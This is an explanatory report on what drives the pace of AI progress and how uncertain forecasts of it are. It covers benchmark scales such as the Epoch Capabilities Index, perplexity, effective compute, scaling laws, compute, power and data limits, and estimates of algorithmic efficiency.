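# What drives the pace of AI progress, and how uncertain forecasts of it are

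## What the pace of AI progress means and how it is measured

The pace of AI progress is the speed at which artificial intelligence systems gain capability, as shown by their performance on defined tasks. The technical factors behind it include computing power, data, more efficient algorithms, new model designs, AI agents that work independently for long periods, AI's own contribution to AI research, and robotics. Forecasters combine these factors to project progress several years ahead, and their projections often differ by years. They disagree partly because the factors are uncertain and partly because capability is hard to measure, since it has no natural unit such as the metre or the second.

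Most leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly running examples through the network, comparing its output with the desired output, and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the error. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which developers then refine in post-training with selected examples and rewards for good answers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers have spent more.

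Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model after training. It affects capability as well as cost, because developers now let models work through intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits this practice with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. A model's score can therefore vary widely with how much inference compute it uses. In data from Epoch AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on a mock mathematics competition exam with no thinking tokens, and 78% when allowed up to 32,000.

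### Benchmarks and the choice of scale

That exam is a benchmark, which is a set of test tasks and a scoring rule that researchers adopt as a common way to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of AI evaluation, adds that the tasks stand in for some wider ability, so a score is only indirect evidence of that ability.

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. According to Epoch AI, this usually takes one to three years. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on the mock competition exam. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 91% on that exam and 27% on the much harder FrontierMath. The measured progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore depends on the benchmark. It was 90 percentage points on the competition exam, but could have been at most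 eight on GSM8K because GPT-4's score was already so high.

A rate of progress exists only relative to a scale. To call one advance twice as large as another, a forecaster needs an interval scale, on which every unit represents the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI has no such scale. Benchmarks rank models fairly reliably, but nobody knows whether raising a score from 10% to 20% takes more or less added capability than raising it from 80% to 90%.

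### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most developed attempt at a single long-run scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which places models and benchmarks on one scale by using the overlaps in which models took which tests. Suppose models A and B score 50% and 90% on an easy test, while B and C score 20% and 60% on a harder one. A and C have no test in common, but B's two scores show how much harder the second test is, which is enough to calculate how far C is above A.

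With many models and benchmarks, a computer finds the positions that best reproduce all the scores at once, using the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated these values for 179 models and 38 benchmarks from 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

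Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Zero has no meaning, so a model at 150 is not "15% better" than one at 130. The effect of one point on a benchmark score depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. A rise from 145 to 150 lifts the expected score from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Near the middle, one point therefore adds about two percentage points on WeirdML and five on ARC-AGI.

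Since September 2024, the best models have gained about 14 points a year on the index, in a roughly straight line, according to Epoch AI. Whether that pace is steady or explosive depends on the units. When the index launched, five points matched roughly one doubling of the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that an AI completes half the time. If that still holds, 14 points a year means task length grows sevenfold each year. Claude Opus 4.6 scored five points above Claude Opus 4.5, released ten weeks earlier. Converted to hours of work, that gain is larger than all earlier progress combined, as the y-axis essay points out.

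The index does not measure speed or price, Ho and colleagues note, and its benchmarks skew towards mathematics and reasoning and often leave out the complications of real work. A specialised model can score low while excelling in its own field, and a developer can inflate a model's score by tuning it to popular tests. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7, with nearly the same interval.

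Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which gives some support for measuring capability with a single number. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the weighted sum of benchmarks that best accounts for the differences among models captures about half the variation. A weaker second pattern, strong on agent tasks but poor on vision and advanced mathematics, fits Anthropic's Claude models. The shared pattern might reflect one underlying ability that improves results on every benchmark. It might equally reflect developers working on every field at once, in which case the index will keep rising only as long as they keep investing in each field separately. The difference matters a lot for forecasts, but benchmark scores look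 much the same either way.

A more technical objection is that the formula assumes scores follow the same S-shaped curve on every benchmark, and this assumption determines the distances between models. The y-axis essay concedes that a different curve would not change the broad picture. Its larger objection is that benchmark designers build tests to separate current models, so a change in how they design tests could look like a change in AI. Epoch AI treats a change in the slope of the index as a real change in speed. This seems reasonable for large and lasting changes, but less so for the gap between two neighbouring releases.

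### Perplexity of base models

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that needs no test questions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for tracking the perplexity of base models: how well they predict text that was absent from their training data. For each token in the text, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

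log-perplexity = average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that always splits its probability evenly among ten tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 10. Lower values are better, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

OpenAI measures log-perplexity mainly on its own internal code, where GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 to choosing among 2.1. These differences are small, but Pachocki reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76, and he expects more new capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on limits in these units and keep their models' scores above them until they can better understand and monitor the models.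 PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named no first limit and no date.

Pachocki concedes that companies use different test texts, that perplexity corresponds to no task anyone cares about, and that its lowest achievable value is unknown, so progress may appear to slow near that floor while capability leaps. The most serious gap is that perplexity doesn't capture what happens after pretraining. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Over the same period, the ECI rose from 126 to 153. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may distort the perplexity comparison somewhat, but it probably doesn't explain the contrast with a 27-point rise in the ECI. Much of the progress came from post-training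 and from models that reason before they answer. Perplexity is therefore best treated as a measure of pretraining, and comparisons between companies need matching conditions. Microsoft could compare its 0.819 with OpenAI's figures only because it used the same test text and tokens.

### Effective compute

The ECI and perplexity describe results. To connect results to causes, researchers use effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, relative to a base year. It follows that

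growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency

where each growth is a factor per year. Say a developer trains its largest model with 10^26 operations in the base year. A year later it spends four times as much compute, and better methods have cut the compute needed for any given performance to a third. The new model takes 4 × 10^26 operations, but matching it with the old methods would have taken 1.2 × 10^27. Effective compute has grown 4 × 3 = 12-fold. Three such years give a factor of 1,728, made up of 64 from compute and 27 from efficiency.

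Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so compute adds 0.60 powers of ten a year and efficiency adds 0.48, for a total of 1.08. This form is more useful because Ho and colleagues find that estimated capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. A steady multiplication of effective compute should then add a steady number of points to the index. If training compute stopped growing and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, the yearly gain in this example would fall by more than half, from 1.08 to 0.48. The fourfold growth in compute is close to the measured trend, but the threefold growth in efficiency is far less certain.

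The identity holds by definition, but in practice its two terms are not independent. Some methods save a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the apparent gain from better algorithms comes from using more compute. Gains from better data are usually counted in the efficiency term too. So are gains from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, because the usual count omits the compute used for the larger model. The equation does not include inference compute.

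### The parts the factors play

| Part | Factors | How they act |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Computing power, data | Developers put more into each model |
| Efficiency | Algorithms, architectures | Each unit of input yields more capability |
| Feedback | Automated AI research | AI raises the rate at which efficiency improves |
| Capabilities that also speed later progress | Agentic autonomy, robotics | AI takes over work, digital or physical, that produces the next generation |

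Adding up the contributions of all these factors would count some gains twice. If an AI agent discovers a training method that halves the compute a model needs, that gain is already counted under algorithmic efficiency. Automated research explains the gain and should not be counted separately. Agentic autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without supervision, is mainly a result of progress, but it becomes a cause when developers use agents for research. OpenAI has begun to publish measurements, which it calls preliminary, of how much its agentic systems contribute to its own research. Robots could similarly contribute by building and running the physical infrastructure that AI depends on, though the delays there are different.

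### Terms for forecasts

The median of a forecast is the value that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. The forecaster gives the outcome a 5% chance of falling below the 5th percentile and a 95% chance of falling below the 95th. A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if some assumption holds.

Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI projected that a record-setting model released at the end of December would score about 170 on the ECI, with a 5th percentile of 166 and a 95th percentile of 176. This range includes uncertainty from errors in the scores and from the scatter of models around the trend line, but it holds only if the trend stays linear.

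## Computing power and data, and how fast they can grow

### Scaling laws

Developers can estimate how much a larger training run will improve a model before they pay for it. They use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs of different sizes. To fit one, researchers hold the architecture, the training method and the mix of text fixed. They vary the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and the number of training tokens, and then measure each model's loss. For a language model, the loss is the log-perplexity described above. The results usually lie close to a power law:

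loss = E + k × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, and k and b are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no model can predict exactly which word a writer will choose next. More compute shrinks only the part of the loss above E. If b is 0.05, ten times as much compute multiplies that part by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which removes 11% of it. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. Steady improvement therefore takes exponentially growing compute. When compute grows 4.4-fold a year, each tenfold increase takes about 19 months.

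A more detailed version separates the parameters N from the training tokens D:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If a developer adds parameters but no new text, the part of the model's error due to limited size shrinks, but the part due to limited data stays the same. Beyond some point, then, more compute without more data improves the model very little.

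The loss is an average over all tokens, few of which involve any particular skill. Useful tasks also tend to require many correct steps in a row. If a task has 20 steps, errors are independent, and any error makes the whole task fail, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of such tasks. At 90% per step it will complete 12%, and at 99%, 82%. Smooth improvement in each step can therefore look like no progress followed by a sudden new ability.

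Epoch AI's 2025 study of current trends, *AI in 2030*, finds that benchmark scores usually improve predictably with scale once a model does better than random guessing. Before then, nobody can say how much more compute the model needs to reach that point. Even afterwards, scale predicts scores only loosely when models differ in design and data. Training compute accounts for 45% of the variation in scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

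Epoch AI found little public evidence that scaling laws had broken down, though some commentators have argued that scaling has "hit a wall". GPT-4.5, one of the first models known to use much more training compute than GPT-4, scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, where the trend was 14% for each tenfold increase in compute. The more convincing objection is that the money, chips, power and data for each further increase in scale are harder to supply.

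### What compute growth is made of

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. For a single run,

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

*The 2030 Compute Landscape* (Heffernan) reports Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth in training compute for leading models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.7-fold a year, the length of training runs 1.5-fold, and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. Together these give about 3.6-fold growth a year, somewhat less than the measured total, so the breakdown is only approximate.

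Run length has the least room left to grow. A developer that trains for too long risks losing its lead to a rival that starts later with better chips and methods, and Epoch AI cites reports that leading runs have settled at about two months. If runs don't get longer, the other two factors would give only 2.4-fold growth a year at their past rates. Developers can keep up the old pace only by adding chips faster. OpenAI has done so. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Company totals also include inference and experiments, but they are more important evidence now because developers have released little about individual training runs since early 2025.

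Growth in purchased compute is growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The estimate uses the chips' theoretical peak speeds, and real workloads can fall well short of these.

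That measure excludes past gains from less precise arithmetic. Halving the bits used for each number roughly doubles a chip's speed. Developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little or no room to go further, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

Capital spending by the largest data-centre owners was growing about 70% a year in 2025. Multiplying 1.70 by 1.49 gives 2.5, the same growth rate that Epoch AI published in October 2026. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI, the rate was roughly sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Signs of further slowing since 2024 are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before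 Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the TPUs (Google's AI chips) that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, which is one sign that growth remains strong.

The record for computing power in a single data centre has grown faster than chip sales. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. Leading developers can expand faster than the industry as long as they can take a growing share of its chips.

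### Capacity to run agents

Peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many AI agents a chip can serve. An agent working on a long task keeps a lot of text in memory and adds a little at each step, so the chip spends much of its time moving data. Li estimated the capacity of all AI chips sold to date for this kind of work in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026). *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the estimate, describes a test workload with 262,000 tokens already in memory and about 1,000 new ones per request. It reports that capacity for this workload rose 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 5.1, while peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic rose only 2.6-fold.

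Blackwell chips account for most of the difference. They made up half of the peak computing power in mid-2026 but 73% of the capacity for agents. The estimate is of what the hardware could do in theory. In a check with the model Kimi K3, the GB300, a Blackwell chip, reached about half the predicted throughput. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow. Moving from the older H200 to the GB300 multiplied each chip's capacity for agents by eight, while moving from the GB300 to Rubin should multiply it by about 2.2. Even the recent growth may not have been enough for buyers, since Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

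### Capital

Epoch AI projects that the largest training run of 2030 will use about 10^29 FLOP if training compute stays on trend. That is 200 times its estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. The projection assumes that investment keeps growing, and Epoch AI found no technical limit that would clearly prevent a run of that size. A 2024 Epoch AI study reached much the same conclusion, but its supply estimates are now largely outdated because it predates reasoning models and the spending of 2025 and 2026.

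The hardware for such a run would cost about $200 billion. Any one model would be charged far less, in the billions, because the owner can use the same chips for years. In 2025, Epoch AI judged that existing spending plans were enough to keep compute growing on trend until 2028. After that, its projection depends on AI revenue roughly tripling each year, or on investors expecting it to.

Spending and revenue have since grown faster than that study assumed. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft had $230 billion in capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. Analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027. AI revenue reached an annual rate of $345 billion in October 2026, up 4.2-fold from a year earlier.

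However, all of these companies except Microsoft now invest more than their operations bring in, so they have come to depend on lenders and shareholders. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest funding round but raised $11 billion. If investors lose confidence, capital could therefore become the limit at any time, well before the economy runs out of money to lend.

### Chip production

Chip supply already limits AI developers, whose leaders have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. It depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and on three makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to each chip. Total output can grow only as fast as the slowest-growing of these suppliers.

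According to Epoch AI, AI chip production in 2025 was limited by memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processor), not by the supply of processors. This is fairly encouraging for growth, since it suggests that output could rise before anyone built more of the most complex factories. It doesn't show how far output could rise before processors became the constraint.

The computing power used in leading training runs can grow faster than the world's supply for a while because each run uses only a small share of it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that one run, while under way, occupied about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power. It expected that total to grow 2.3-fold a year and training runs to grow four- to fivefold. If training runs grew 4.5-fold a year, a single run would need every AI chip in the world after about five and a half years, around 2031. Growth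 would have to slow before then, because companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

### Electric power

Chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, but buyers have added them much faster than that. The power demand of leading training runs has grown 2.1-fold a year, and Epoch AI projects that the largest run of 2030 will need about 10 gigawatts, more than all but the largest power stations produce. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts across all its data centres at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that the company forecast a total in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027.

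Whether power limits AI training before 2030 depends largely on whether a single training run can use several sites. Google has already trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data centre, which spreads the demand over different parts of the grid. Developers can also build gas generators that bypass the grid, or solar panels with batteries. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach at least several gigawatts, but says that anything beyond "low gigawatt" runs may be too hard to organise by 2030. Power therefore looks more likely to delay training runs and raise their cost than to impose a fixed limit on their size, though a developer that had to keep a whole run on one site would run short of power sooner.

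### Data

Epoch AI estimates the stock of public text written by people at between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens. Training datasets for language models have grown 2.7-fold a year. If that trend continues, leading training runs could use all of this text before 2030, and plausibly before 2027. The earlier date is more likely if developers overtrain their models, which means training a small model on more text than is optimal under the scaling law so that it is cheaper to run.

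Images, audio and video might enlarge the stock of training data tenfold or more. If data use grows 2.7-fold a year, a tenfold increase would last only about 2.3 years. Nobody knows how much such data would improve a model's reasoning or programming.

Synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves, could matter more. It works best where checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, a model attempts many mathematics problems, a program discards the wrong answers, and the correct solutions become training material. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human data to generate trillions of tokens for its reasoning model R1. Because developers can use compute to produce data in this way, training compute could keep growing even if human text runs short. But a model generates what it has already learned to generate, and some early evidence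 suggests that this form of training has trouble producing abilities that the base model lacked.

A related approach uses reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, receives a reward for good results, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. The setting it acts in is called an environment. For programming, this could be a copy of a software project with a bug to fix and tests that determine the reward. The model can practise millions of times, as AlphaZero did when it mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself.

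People still have to build the environments. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading developers, told Transformer that the shortage is of human experts. There are a limited number of top specialists to hire for environments that train models to resist malicious instructions. McIntyre said that trying to go much faster would "just produce slop".

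### Whether data will slow automated research

This shortage matters most for forecasts in which AI takes over AI research and progress then speeds up sharply. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects data to cause little delay, because much of AI research consists of code, which a computer can check, and the experts already work at the companies that need them. Davidson also expects large gains in sample efficiency, or how much a system learns from each example. Human learning shows that such gains are possible. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. An AI that learned that efficiently in many digital fields would probably need little human data to learn a new one.

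Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. People learn on the job how to choose promising experiments, coordinate dozens of projects and run huge computing clusters, and they rarely write down what they learn. Even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed argues, the first months of recordings probably wouldn't produce a useful model, and researchers would then need more time to learn how to use them. Such delays could make a rapid acceleration take several years longer.

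The two sides agree that AI companies can obtain more data but disagree about how long it takes. Most of the disagreement is about sample efficiency, which is how much a model learns from a given amount of data. If automated researchers can find a way for models to learn from much less data, the shortage of expert recordings will hardly matter. The researchers could test many candidate methods on existing data. Reed doubts that they will find such a method quickly, because inventing a new approach is the kind of work an automated researcher is likely to do worst.

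Rapid progress in mathematics and programming supports Davidson's view on tasks that a computer can mark. It is much weaker evidence about research taste, where it may take months to see that a decision was good. Davidson's view therefore seems stronger for writing and testing code and Reed's for directing a research programme, and a forecast of full automation has to cover both kinds of work.

### Why many forecasts have input growth falling around 2029

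Leading developers have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose their share was 20%, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Then

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold, in line with recent chip sales, the share reaches 80% in about three years, at the end of 2028. From then on, the two companies' compute can't grow much faster than chip production.

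For them to keep growing fourfold a year after that, chip production would have to grow just as fast. Performance per dollar rises by about half each year, so spending on chips and data centres would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of the world economy's current annual output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

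Reinforcement learning may also have used up its room for rapid growth. It began with a small part of each model's training compute, so developers could increase it much faster than the total. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), leading developers said in early 2025 that they could keep up that pace for only one or two more years.

The estimated date of the slowdown could easily be wrong by a year or two because it depends on assumptions about growth and competition. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts recent growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Slower growth at these companies would delay the slowdown, while strong competition from Google, Meta and xAI would bring it forward.

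AI progress would continue even if compute grew more slowly. With flat spending, companies would still add chips, and each generation would be better than the last. In the earlier example of effective compute, cutting compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year would reduce the yearly gain, measured in powers of ten, by 28% if algorithmic efficiency kept improving at the same rate. Efficiency might improve more slowly, because researchers need compute for experiments to find better methods. It might also improve faster if AI takes over more of the research. Robots that could build chip plants and power supplies would ease the physical limits on compute, but only if they arrived in time.

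## Algorithmic efficiency and how it is estimated

If computing power grows more slowly after 2029, AI progress will depend more on better training methods. How quickly those methods improve is hard to observe, because companies keep most of them secret and introduce many changes in the same model. Researchers have to infer it from models' performance and the compute they used.

The simplest way to estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency is to fix a level of performance and track the least compute that reaches it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. Matching AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, so the compute required halved about every 16 months.

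Estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on the performance level used for comparison. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the measured pace in computer vision could differ about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one, because early models might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach a modern score. Comparing two models can also mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. As Epoch AI points out, repeating that fivefold gain every month for a year would give a 5^12, or 244-million-fold, improvement.

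### The residual method

Another approach uses all the models in a dataset, whatever their performance. Researchers work out how much of the models' improvement extra compute can explain, and attribute the rest, called the residual, to better methods. Similarly, economists measuring productivity credit better technology with the growth in output that extra workers and machines can't explain.

Under the scaling law described earlier, with an exponent b of 0.05, ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible part of the loss by 0.89. Suppose a developer trains one model in 2022 and another in 2024 with ten times the compute, and the reducible loss falls from 1.00 to 0.80. The extra compute explains the fall from 1.00 to 0.89. Reaching 0.80 with the 2022 methods would have taken a further 8.7-fold increase in compute. Algorithmic efficiency therefore rose 8.7-fold in two years, or about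 2.9-fold a year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this idea to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their scores on three standard collections of text. They added time to the scaling law:

loss = A / (N × e^(nt))^α + B / (D × e^(dt))^β

N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and t is the number of years since a reference date. n and d are the rates at which models get better at using parameters and data. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate n + d. The formula omits the irreducible loss E, which could not be estimated precisely from the data.

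They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. To convert a halving time into a yearly gain, use

yearly gain = 2^(12 / halving time in months)

A halving time of eight months means that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, each year. The central estimate of 8.4 months gives 2.7-fold growth a year, and the interval runs from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Forecasters usually round the estimate to threefold. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval with updated data and got a much wider one, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

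The trend implies a compounded gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, though Ho and colleagues warn that no comparison in their data shows a gain that large. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it contributed more to progress than algorithms did.

The main statistical weakness is that the exponent b is hard to estimate from past models, because developers differ in skill as well as in budget. If b were 0.06 in the example above, compute would explain more of the improvement, and the same two models would imply a gain of only 2.0-fold a year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that such estimates can be wrong when developers' choice of compute depends on the quality of their methods, which the data don't fully record. The estimate of algorithmic progress is too low if developers with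 better methods also use more compute, because the fit attributes some of the effect of their skill to compute, and too high if they use less. Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, concedes in his review for Epoch AI that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the study found.

### Estimates since 2024

The 2025 benchmark study by Ho and colleagues, which introduced the method behind the ECI, measured efficiency with capability scores instead of loss. It covers newer models and some of the gains from post-training. Its main estimate is that efficiency improves sixfold a year. Tracking the compute needed to reach fixed levels of capability gave a central estimate of tenfold, but individual results ranged from twofold to 400-fold.

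MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher figure. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, fitted a trend to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. This measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. Developers who are catching up can use distillation, which needs a stronger model to learn from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model BERT with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used for BERT itself. A leading developer trying to reach a new level of capability has no stronger model to learn from, so catch-up rates probably overstate how much its own efficiency improves.

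In February 2026 Ho reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI. His best guess was that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year for all training, including post-training, though he says this guess might change from day to day.

The newest estimate is much lower, partly because it mainly measures the efficiency of inference. Tadepalli (2026) needed this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* to estimate how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run. Judging by the prices of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), and after allowing for better hardware, the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on GPQA has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. Pooling this with three estimates for training gave 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli found that uncertainty about this rate had more effect than all other inputs combined on whether automated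 research would keep accelerating.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest, provides evidence that avoids some of the statistical problems. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as they can, using the same data and the same eight chips. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds that the results fit a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. Counting better data and better use of data raises the estimate to about 2.2-fold a year, although the details of how OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 are uncertain.

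| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining, measured by benchmarks | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with existing capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training, by judgement | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
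| Gundlach, 2026 | Small models with fixed data | 1.6-fold | |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Mainly inference | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The ranges are not directly comparable. For example, Epoch AI's range is an 80% interval, while the 2025 benchmark study's range covers results from different model families.

Some of the estimates agree more closely than their methods justify. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply halving times of six to eight months: the 2024 result for pretraining, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate based on the price of running open models. Each could be right or wrong independently of the others, so their agreement adds little confidence.

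### What the estimates leave out

The 2024 study excludes post-training. Later studies include some of its benefits, but developers publish too little about how much compute post-training uses for anyone to measure a trend. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some mathematics and science benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training compute. This was a one-time gain that also made each answer more expensive, so it can't simply be added to a yearly rate.

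The residual method also cannot separate better algorithms from better data. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, it would have risen about a million-fold between the two models, which seems far more than the changes in architecture can explain. Ho suspects that most of the gain came from data, since developers now filter their text carefully and generate much of it to suit the tasks they care about.

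Gundlach is less sure. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, used under 30 billion tokens of newer text to match the largest GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. GPT-2 probably needed about 100 billion tokens. But OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, while Karpathy used mostly fresh text and balanced model size and data better. Gundlach estimates that better text alone accounts for a two- to fourfold gain over the whole period. He thinks data may matter more for specialised benchmarks, where developers can choose text that resembles the test.

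Inference efficiency differs from training efficiency, and both differ from the price of inference. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, put the gain in inference efficiency at about threefold a year for open-weight models, while the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to 13-fold. Prices also reflect cheaper hardware and competition between companies. A forecaster who used falling prices to measure algorithmic efficiency, and then added growth in hardware, would count the hardware twice.

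These choices can change a forecast a lot. Genewein and colleagues multiply annual growth of 1.5-fold in hardware performance per dollar, 2.5-fold in investment and threefold in algorithmic efficiency, which gives 11-fold annual growth in effective compute. Replacing their threefold efficiency figure with Epoch AI's tenfold guess would raise the total to 38-fold.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

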